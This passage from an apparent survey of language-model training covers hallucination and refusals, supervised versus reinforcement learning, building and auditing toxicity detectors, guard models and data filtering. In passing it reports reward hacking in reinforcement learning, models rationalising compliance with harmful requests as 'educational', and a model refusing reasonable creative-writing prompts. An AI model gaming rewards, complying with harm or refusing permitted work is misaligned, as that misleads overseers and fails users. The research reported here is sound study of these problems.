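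More frequent refusals can't fully explain the gain in accuracy, because on WildHalu the model refused only 11 per cent of the questions and its remaining answers were still more accurate. The refusals were also fairly appropriate. Most concerned subjects about which the ordinary model made things up, and the model refused 66 per cent of questions about invented concepts, compared with 44 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But it also refused some reasonable requests. Its IFEval score fell from 57.5 to 54.3 per cent, entirely because it refused 30 of the 541 prompts, most of which asked for creative writing.

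The most direct evidence for the cause comes from an experiment in which Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in training while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. When every knowledge-dependent claim was known, 51.8 per cent of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5 per cent when half were known and 39.1 per cent when none were. Cleaning a dataset only roughly may therefore do little to help. The responses in the last two groups were also shorter, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

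Results for Olmo 3 7B were similar. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 77.9 to 82.7 per cent on WildHalu and from 37.3 to 47.3 per cent for biographies. The officially released Olmo 3 model, which had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning, reached 78.5 and 51.8 per cent, so later training can also reduce invention. A larger dataset did not reduce it, as Qwen3-4B-Base trained on Tülu 3, a much bigger collection, still had only 34.4 per cent of its biographical claims supported. Becker and colleagues present Recall Rewrite more as a way to study the problem than as a method for large datasets, because it requires so many calls to other models.

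### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on someone else's responses, and reinforcement learning trains it on its own. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, show how closely the two are related. Write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction

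E[*r*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*y*|*x*)],

where *r* is the reward and the average E is over responses that the model itself writes. Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration *y*\* follows ∇ log π(*y*\*|*x*). That is the same expression with a peculiar reward, which is zero for every response except an exact copy of the demonstration and 1/π(*y*\*|*x*) for that copy. The less likely the model was to write the demonstration, the larger the reward. Supervised fine-tuning therefore pulls hardest towards text that is least like the model's own.

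This helps to explain why it tends to cause more forgetting, meaning the loss of abilities that the model had before. A new task usually has many acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens those the model already sometimes gives, while supervised fine-tuning drags it to whichever one the demonstrator wrote. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far the tuned model has moved from the base model, as measured by the KL divergence between their responses to the new task. For two probability distributions *p* and *q* this is

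KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)),

which is zero when they are identical and grows as they part. If the rule held reliably, a developer could predict forgetting without testing any of the old abilities.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but its link between forgetting and KL divergence was weaker. The correlation was 0.52, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning on text produced by reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting, so the source of the training text seems to matter at least as much as the algorithm.

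Generalisation, or doing well on tasks unlike the training examples, has been more controversial. The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 comparison by Chu and colleagues on synthetic tasks. Several later studies attributed much of the difference to how researchers had done the supervised training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) blamed prompts that always used the same wording. When the training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning, supervised models matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning on new instructions and harder problems.

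Ren and colleagues found that others had stopped training too early. After one epoch on mathematics, their model had improved at mathematics but little elsewhere, and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight epochs, its scores on programming, science and instruction following fell and then rose above the base model's. Responses were longest when scores were lowest, so a developer can use length as a simple sign that training is unfinished. Even training on reasoning about an arithmetic game improved the competition mathematics score, presumably because the model learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking. Smaller models given the same data mostly learned to write at length.

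Training on long mathematical reasoning had wider benefits, but it also made the models less safe. They complied with more harmful requests, sometimes after generating reasoning that described the purpose as educational. Safety fell much less when Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the same data.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on equal amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which raised its average on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training with one correct response per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. They then built a supervised dataset to match, with about 39,000 correct attempts and 98,000 incorrect ones, and the supervised model did about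 as well. It did better still when 90 per cent of the data came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from the larger Qwen3-14B. Larger datasets included more of the rare ways to solve a problem, which seemed to help on unfamiliar tasks.

This doesn't show that supervised training can replace reinforcement learning, because most of the best data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the scores may also be low because of how the answers were formatted. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B response per problem scored 1.1 per cent, far below what guessing would give. It probably answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't parse, and such scores lower the average used to measure "generalisation".

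### Why supervised tuning usually comes first

Supervised tuning gives reinforcement learning some successes to reward, as it did for Verma's search agent. In experiments by Limozin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B began reinforcement learning with a success rate of about 60 per cent on its training attempts because it had first been through supervised fine-tuning. Two methods that mixed the stages started near zero and never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps. Supervised tuning first also saved computation. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 50 steps of reinforcement learning after supervised tuning gave an average of 55.6 on mathematics tests, close to the 57.0 from 500 steps.

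The second stage also made up for some weaknesses of the first, shortening Qwen's responses from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 and raising its average on three non-mathematical tests from 52.4 to 59.9. These experiments covered only mathematical training and two models, and didn't include reinforcement learning directly on a base model. They therefore support the usual order but don't prove that every model needs it. A base model that has seen many worked solutions in midtraining may succeed often enough to begin with reinforcement learning.

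Jiang and colleagues recommend starting with supervised tuning when good demonstrations exist, because it is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning, and they consider it essential when a model is unfamiliar with the task. In reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, a model may find a way to get the reward without doing the task, or settle on a narrow set of responses and stop exploring. Reinforcement learning also needs a computable reward, which is a problem for much of what people ask a dialogue agent, because it is easier to write a good response than a program that recognises one.

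## Labelling toxic text and training a detector on it

People can usually recognise toxic text, but nobody can write a simple rule that does. A list of banned words misses a polite threat and flags a medical leaflet, so detectors have to learn from labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the detector behind its moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for other developers. OpenAI defined categories, gathered passages, had people label them, audited the labels and trained the detector. It then used the detector to choose the next passages to label, and repeated the process.

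### Categories and context

The scheme has five top-level categories. Three of them have severity levels and a level for related text that the detector should not flag. OpenAI calls text that the detector should flag "undesired".

| Category | Undesired text, most severe first | Related text that is not undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Content involving minors; acts that could be illegal in real life; other erotic content | Medical and sex-education material |
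| Hate | Threats or calls for violence against a group; derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | Neutral mentions of a group; hateful statements quoted for comment |
| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats or support for violence | Neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions or support | – |
| Harassment | Text that could torment or annoy real people, or make harassment more likely | – |

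The detector produces eight scores, one for each top category and one each for the most severe levels of sexual content, hate and violence. Severity matters because a call to kill the members of a group can have very different consequences from a claim that they are dishonest. Markov and colleagues also found that finer levels reduced disagreement among labellers.

Many cases are hard to label because the right label depends on context. A novelist may write "I will kill you" as dialogue, and a historian may quote a racist speech to condemn it. OpenAI's scheme labels the novelist's line as violence anyway, although someone using the detector on fiction may want to allow it. The historian's quotation belongs in the right-hand column, but only if the labeller can see that it is a quotation. Medical text is still a problem. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information, found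 that OpenAI's later omni-moderation model flagged "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

Other developers define toxic text differently. Jigsaw, a Google unit, offers a free detector called Perspective and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that under the labelling instructions either condition was enough, so the labels cover more than the published definition. Such differences affect test results. OpenAI's detector beat Perspective on text labelled under OpenAI's scheme, while Perspective did better on most categories of comments from a Jigsaw competition.

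### Finding enough rare text

Most prompts are harmless. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04 per cent involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent were hateful and threatening. To find 1,000 hateful and threatening examples, a developer would need to search nearly six million randomly chosen prompts.

At first, OpenAI had no detector to search for toxic text with, and it found few public examples of self-harm or graphic violence. It therefore had GPT-3 write some from templates that varied details such as the narrator's age and the type of text. These examples helped train a first detector and the labellers.

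After that, OpenAI repeatedly took a large random sample of its customers' text, masked personal information and scored the passages with the latest detector. It chose some passages for labelling at random, so that the training data would still include ordinary traffic. It chose others because they scored above a threshold in some category, and others because they scored close to 0.5, where the detector was least certain. Using a model to choose the examples it is likely to learn most from is called active learning.

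Markov and colleagues measured the benefit of active learning by training one detector with it and another with random selection. Both started from 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the current version of each detector scored 500,000 passages, and labellers then labelled about 2,000 of them, chosen by that detector's selection method.

| Category | Share of random selection | Share of active-learning selection | Ratio |
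|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| All sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Anything undesired | 3.4% | 40.5% | 11.8 |

The top figure is imprecise because 0.03 per cent of about 6,000 randomly chosen passages is only two passages. But in every category, active learning found at least ten times as much undesired text and the resulting detector was better.

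Active learning also concentrates the harmful text that labellers read. Out of every 1,000 passages, a labeller would see about 34 undesired ones with random selection and about 405 with active learning. To collect a given number of harmful examples, labellers have to read that many harmful passages under either method. Active learning saves the developer money by removing most of the harmless passages in between, but this makes each hour of the work worse.

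### Checking the labels

Rarity also makes accuracy a useless measure of a labeller's work. Someone who marked all 100,000 prompts in the earlier example as safe would be right about hateful threats 99.98 per cent of the time without finding any. OpenAI instead audited labellers using the F-1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are undesired, and recall is the share of undesired passages that someone flagged. The score is

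F-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high.

For each category, the auditors took ten random passages that labellers had marked as undesired and ten to which the detector gave a probability above 50 per cent. The first ten show where labellers flagged safe passages (false alarms), and the second ten show where they failed to flag undesired ones (misses). Suppose an auditor agrees with eight of the first ten labels and finds nine undesired passages in the second ten, six of which the labellers had marked. The labellers then have 14 correct flags, two false alarms and three misses. Their precision is 0.88, their recall is 0.82 and their F-1 score is 0.85, compared with an F-1 score of zero if they had marked every passage safe.

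The audit shows which category is being mislabelled, so that OpenAI can retrain labellers on it. But twenty passages give only a rough score, and the audit can't reveal harmful text that both the labellers and the detector missed. OpenAI also held regular meetings about borderline cases and disagreements between labellers and auditors, then added examples and clearer definitions to the labelling instructions.

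OpenAI also used the detector to find labelling mistakes. It split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. It flagged passages whose score contradicted their label, and auditors read a random sample of them. If more than 30 per cent of the sample had wrong labels, labellers went through all the flagged passages again.

OpenAI built the detector from a small GPT model. It replaced the layer that predicts the next token with eight small networks, one for each score, so the detector can score text but can't write it. OpenAI then trained the model on the labelled passages for up to three epochs.

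### What synthetic text added

Even when its training labels are correct, a detector can learn to flag harmless phrases that often appear in toxic text. In OpenAI's training data, 21 examples contained the phrase "all immigrants", and 17 of them were hateful, so an early detector flagged the phrase by itself. Another flagged "black women". To find such errors, Markov and colleagues deleted tokens from training examples for as long as the detector stayed confident. This cut the average passage from 722 characters to 16. About 97 per cent of the remaining fragments were unsafe, but others consisted of things like punctuation. Testers also found that the "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

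OpenAI dealt with some of these shortcuts by adding synthetic examples. In a template such as "[subject] is selfish", a program filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. The detector had to learn that neither the insult nor the name of the group was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

Adding 69,000 such curated examples to about 90,000 public ones raised the detector's score for identifying hate in customers' text from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the detector's precision as its threshold is lowered from the strictest setting to one that catches every hateful passage. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of passages that are hateful.

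Two other results make the gain less impressive. When OpenAI used a training method that pushes the model to represent public and customer text in similar ways, the hate score fell from 0.491 to 0.476 with the synthetic examples. Under ordinary training, adding 60,000 labelled passages from OpenAI's customers raised the hate score from 0.551 to 0.843. The self-harm score rose from 0.063 to only 0.086 with the synthetic examples, then to 0.621 with the customers' passages. Synthetic text could fix particular faults, but it was a poor substitute for labelled text from the setting where the detector would be used.

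Large amounts of unchecked synthetic text made the detector worse. OpenAI generated twice as many examples as it had labelled ones, and assumed that a text was undesired if its prompt had asked for that. Markov and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels worsened the performance of a model that already had plenty of good data.

### Public datasets

Most researchers can't use a company's customer data, so they rely on public datasets. The best known are *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) and Civil Comments, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Two newer datasets, *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and ModerationBench, from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and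 colleagues, 2026), include random samples of social media posts.

| Dataset | Text | Source of the labels | Share labelled toxic, hateful or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 1.8 million comments on news sites | Crowd workers | 8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 100,000 sentence openings from web pages | Perspective | about 22% |
| ToxiGen | 274,186 statements by GPT-3 about 13 minority groups | The prompt that GPT-3 received | 50% |
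| HateDay | 240,000 tweets from one day in 2022 | 36 trained labellers, three per tweet | 0.7% |
| ModerationBench | 4,000 Bluesky posts, some with images | The researchers | 2.7% of the 1,000 random posts |

Some Civil Comments labels come from only a few people. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) gives ten as the usual number of labellers per comment, but Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that 66 per cent of the 1.25 million comments they studied had only four. Under their rule, two votes out of four are enough to label a comment toxic. The labellers also saw each comment without the one it answered. Overall, 8 per cent of comments were labelled toxic, compared with 28 per cent of those that mentioned homosexuality, which could lead a detector to treat the topic as a sign of toxicity.

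Gehman and colleagues labelled the full RealToxicityPrompts set with Perspective rather than by hand. They took equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of Perspective scores, split each sentence in half and scored the halves. They also checked 100 web documents by hand, and their judgements agreed with Perspective's 88 per cent of the time. But Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same prompts and found 11,676 toxic ones instead of 21,744. When they rescored unchanged outputs from HELM, a public comparison of language models, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity.

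Another problem, described by Hartmann and colleagues, is that researchers used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the models trained on it. A model that copied Perspective's errors could therefore get a good grade. Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

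Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen to supply hateful text without slurs and harmless text about the same groups, which scraped datasets lack. Its labels are unreliable, however, because GPT-3 did not always write what the prompt called for. In a check of 250 statements, people agreed with the "toxic" label for 67.7 per cent of ordinary examples, but for only 40.3 per cent of examples generated with a method designed to fool a detector. Such examples make up only about 5 per cent of the dataset.

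Training on ToxiGen still improved HateBERT, a detector of abusive language. On DynaHate, a dataset of text written by people, HateBERT's chance of scoring a hateful passage above a harmless one rose from 47 to 66 per cent after training on a sample of ToxiGen. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result with noisy synthetic text, because HateBERT initially did no better than chance on DynaHate, whereas OpenAI's detector already had a large set of carefully labelled examples.

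Later datasets address particular faults in earlier ones. According to *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), FairPrism builds on ToxiGen, but people labelled its machine-written text, and it includes each person's judgements separately. *ToxiREX* (2026) covers toxicity in context. Students and university staff labelled its text, which is in languages including Spanish, Turkish and Arabic. The older datasets are still used. For example, *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests current models on Civil Comments and on the test set that OpenAI released with its 2022 detector.

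### When labellers disagree

Labellers often disagree about whether a passage is toxic. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item. Tonneau and colleagues achieved much higher agreement by giving labellers extensive rules and making them practise until they reached 0.7. The three labellers of each HateDay tweet then agreed 93.4 per cent of the time, but that figure makes their labelling look more consistent than it was because so few of the tweets were hateful.

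Strict rules are appropriate if a developer wants to enforce one policy. OpenAI took this approach with its detailed instructions and meetings. The resulting labels are consistent, but they reflect the views of whoever wrote the rules. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that their data and categories mostly reflect an American context. If a developer wants to know how different people see a passage, rules that force agreement remove that information.

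Labellers disagree partly because of who they are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which labellers with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings from members of the group a passage was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic, perhaps because they misread slang or jokes that members considered harmless. For some other groups, outsiders gave lower ratings than members did, so developers can't correct outsiders' ratings by making them all stricter or all more lenient.

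Most datasets hide these differences. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate speech datasets and found that more than half gave no information about the labellers' backgrounds, and that the most common way to settle disagreement was a majority vote. If three of five labellers see nothing wrong with a stereotype and the two who belong to the stereotyped group find it hateful, the label is "not hateful", and the detector learns to classify the stereotype as acceptable.

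Keeping the separate votes avoids this. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) collected an average of 15 new ratings from specialised groups of labellers for each of 25,500 comments in the Civil Comments dataset, and published every rating. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) trains a detector to predict how labellers from different groups would judge a passage, depending on whom the passage targets, and reports better predictions on two toxicity datasets. The developer must still decide whose judgement counts, as with preference rankings.

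### Dialect, identity and the word "you"

Biased labels and unbalanced examples both lead detectors to flag harmless text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues of detectors trained on common hate speech datasets. The detectors were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers called fewer of them offensive, so at least part of the bias came from the labelling. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model and still found more false alarms for African American English than for standard English at almost every threshold.

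Names of groups cause a similar error. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on simple made-up sentences. The first version rated a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as less toxic than a toxic sentence without the word only 43 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Jigsaw then added harmless training examples about groups that people often attack, and the later version got 91 per cent of these comparisons right. On real comments, the improvement appeared mainly in short ones, where Jigsaw had added the most examples.

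Detectors can also miss abuse in languages with less training data. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

General language models, which developers now use as detectors, have a different bias. Yue and Vance found that all seven they tested were too quick to flag comments containing "you". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12 per cent of harmless comments that didn't contain "you" or related words such as "your", and 51 per cent of those with four or more such words. A single human labeller wrongly flagged 6 and 10 per cent respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

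This error is large enough to create false research findings. People say "you" more often deep in a chain of replies, so toxicity seemed to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when Haiku labelled the comments, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two-thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment each reply answered made the distortion larger.

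### How good detectors are in 2026

Developers of current detectors, often called guard models, report high scores on benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two open models with average F-1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 out of 100 for recognising harmful prompts on seven benchmarks. The best earlier model in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 87.0. The HaloGuard models scored lowest on toxic conversation, at 83.5 and 84.5. In *GLiGuard* (2026), PolyGuard-Qwen had the best average for prompts, at 89.4, and Qwen3Guard had the best for responses, at 84.1. PolyGuard-Qwen's average for prompts differs by more than two points between the two papers, so small differences between reports mean little. The 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma did worse than several much smaller models.

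Scores on ordinary posts are far lower. Majumdar and colleagues gave general models Bluesky's written moderation policy and tested them on random posts and on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful. Most of the labelled posts really were harmful.

| Detector | F-1, posts Bluesky had labelled | F-1, random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
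| Bluesky's own system | 0.91 | 0.22 |

In a random sample of posts, Gemini found two-thirds of the unsafe ones, but nearly half of the posts it flagged were safe. The sample contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so these figures are uncertain, but the drop in performance is too large to be due to chance.

A score can drop this much just because harmful posts are rarer. A detector that catches 90 per cent of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones has an F-1 score of 0.92 if half the posts in a test are harmful. If 2.7 per cent are harmful, as in the random Bluesky posts, the same detector's score falls to 0.49, because in every 1,000 posts it flags about 24 harmful ones and 49 harmless ones.

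Real posts are also harder to judge than test sentences. Tonneau and colleagues tested a range of 2024 detectors using average precision, essentially the same score OpenAI used for hate. The detectors averaged 87.2 per cent on short test sentences covering known difficulties, 40 per cent on academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on HateDay. Many false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which were much more common than hateful ones. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hate speech.

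Special training did not improve detection on Bluesky's posts. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, scored 0.14 on the randomly sampled posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap, which suggests that it had learned one scheme of categories and could not easily switch to another. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the policy did help the general models, roughly halving the number of posts they flagged and raising their F-1 scores by up to 25 per cent. A developer can now get a usable detector by writing a good policy, without labelling thousands of passages to train one, but Majumdar and colleagues still had to read and label 4,000 posts to measure how well their detectors worked.

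## Using toxic-text labels to filter data, block outputs and teach refusals

Developers often combine data filtering, output blocking and refusal training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered sexually explicit and similar material out of the pretraining text. They then trained a second copy of the pretrained model only on safety data and used distillation to combine that copy's behaviour with the main model's abilities.

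### Filtering the training data

A filter drops documents that score above a threshold, so how much it removes depends on the threshold the developer chooses. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured the downsides of different thresholds. They used Perspective to score documents in C4, a collection of web pages already filtered with a list of banned words, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the documents left at each threshold.

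The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic, again judged by Perspective. A higher loss in the last column means the model was worse at predicting toxic text.

| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Toxic continuation, harmless prompts | Toxic continuation, toxic prompts | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 3.16 |
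| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 3.52 |

Only 0.6 per cent of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, so nearly everything these filters removed was probably harmless by that measure. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

Filtering made the model worse at predicting toxic text, which is partly the point, but also worse at predicting text by and about minorities. Before filtering, it predicted sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, and afterwards it did worse on those about actresses. Its predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which it had previously predicted better than text about European Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English typical of white users.

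Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern when they detoxified an already trained GPT-2. One of their methods, which steers the model away from toxic wording as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned groups such as gay people or Muslims. Crowd workers also found that detoxified models strayed off topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

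Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between groups to the same biased labels and unbalanced examples that make detectors flag harmless text. A model trained on this data to avoid toxicity also learns to avoid the dialect and the names of the groups. The methods were trained on news comments and tested on tweets, which may explain some of the general rise in perplexity but doesn't easily explain the gap.

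Newer filters have similar problems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on English web text and examined the sentences that at least one had flagged. Of these sentences, the banned-word list used for C4 flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3 per cent of those mentioning Central Americans, while the HateBERT detector flagged 0.4 per cent. The C4 list consists of sexual vocabulary, and the study doesn't control for what the sentences are about, so some of these gaps may come from pornographic pages that name the groups.

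Two linguistics interns read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged, including one about how to examine a wart. This figure isn't a false-alarm rate, because the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the interns judged whether deleting a sentence would do more harm than keeping it, not whether it was toxic.

Filtering for general quality cannot replace filtering for toxicity. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes a classifier that kept text resembling a collection of good web pages. It removed 45 per cent of all sentences but kept 69.3 per cent of those that other filters had classified as harmful. Removing the same share of sentences at random would have kept about 55 per cent of the harmful ones.

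The best small test of filtering is *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which used the BabyLM corpus. It reports that 3.39 per cent of the corpus's sentences were toxic or hateful, and that dropping them made a model significantly less biased and slightly less capable. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic text itself must have contributed to the bias. When Llama 3.3 rewrote the toxic sentences instead, performance improved slightly but bias barely fell.

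Filtering can also work very well to keep a model from learning a subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models, and it slowed the largest models' learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000. This result may not carry over to toxicity, which is largely a way of speaking that a model can pick up from fragments anywhere, rather than a body of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

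A filter that can remove abuse can also remove political opinions or mentions of historical events. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety techniques, adds that when someone filters a public dataset, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing.

### When toxic training text helps

All of this assumes that less toxic text is better if the side effects are tolerable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some toxic text in the training data makes a model easier to detoxify later. A language model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training data, the model may mix it up with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it then damages them too. With more toxic examples, the model should represent toxicity more distinctly.

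Researchers trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering was the most successful. It involves finding directions in the model's internal state that correspond to toxicity, then pushing the state away from them as the model generates text. The table gives average toxicity on prompts from ToxiGen, on a scale from 0 to 100.

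| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as it had without steering. Strong steering made the 4chan model much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. When more than 10 per cent of the training data was 4chan text, steering worked less well, but still better than on the clean model.

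For supervised fine-tuning, the advantage was less than two points. The fine-tuning data consisted of general instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether toxic pretraining text would make refusal training work better.

Results from small models trained on one forum don't settle whether to filter, though Li and colleagues call them a definitive answer. Their idea fits a finding by Welbl and colleagues that a toxicity classifier built on the internal state of their most heavily filtered model was slightly less accurate. But without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the steering out, so a company that controls how people use its model has more reason to try this method than one that releases the weights.

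### Blocking outputs

A detector can also check prompts or answers while the system is running. Checking the prompt lets the software refuse a harmful request before using any computation on an answer. Checking the answer can also catch harmful text generated from a harmless-looking prompt, but the user has to wait for the check or may see text that the software then withdraws.

The software can try again instead of showing an error message. Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate detector scored as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, they used the one it scored as least toxic. This reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 44 to 5 per cent. The strictest filtering of the training data had reduced it only to 17 per cent and required training a new model.

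False alarms are the main cost. Suppose that a model writes a million responses, of which one in 1,000 is toxic, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of toxic responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It then blocks 900 toxic responses and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8 per cent of the blocked responses are toxic. In general, if *r* is the share of responses that are toxic, *s* the share of toxic responses that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, the share of blocks that are correct is

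*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent for half the blocks in this example to be correct. The developer could lower it that far by raising the threshold, but would then miss more toxic responses.

The share of correct blocks also falls as the model improves. If better training cuts toxic responses to one in 10,000, the same detector blocks 90 toxic responses and 9,999 harmless ones, and less than 1 per cent of its blocks are correct. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, people judged most continuations with high toxicity scores to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 per cent of the high-scoring continuations from their most heavily filtered model.

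Guard models differ in what they flag, so which harmless answers a system blocks depends on the model its developer picks. Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guard models of the same size, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other fairly well (0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but Llama Guard's agreement with them was only 0.34 and 0.30. Among sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, two-thirds of Llama Guard's alarms were about intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's were about toxicity and the portrayal of groups.

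All three guards flagged sentences about women more often than those about men, and sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people. Guards may therefore block more answers about groups that pretraining filters have already made rarer in the training text. But the test used isolated sentences from web pages, so these rates may not carry over to real conversations.

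### Pairing harmful prompts with good responses

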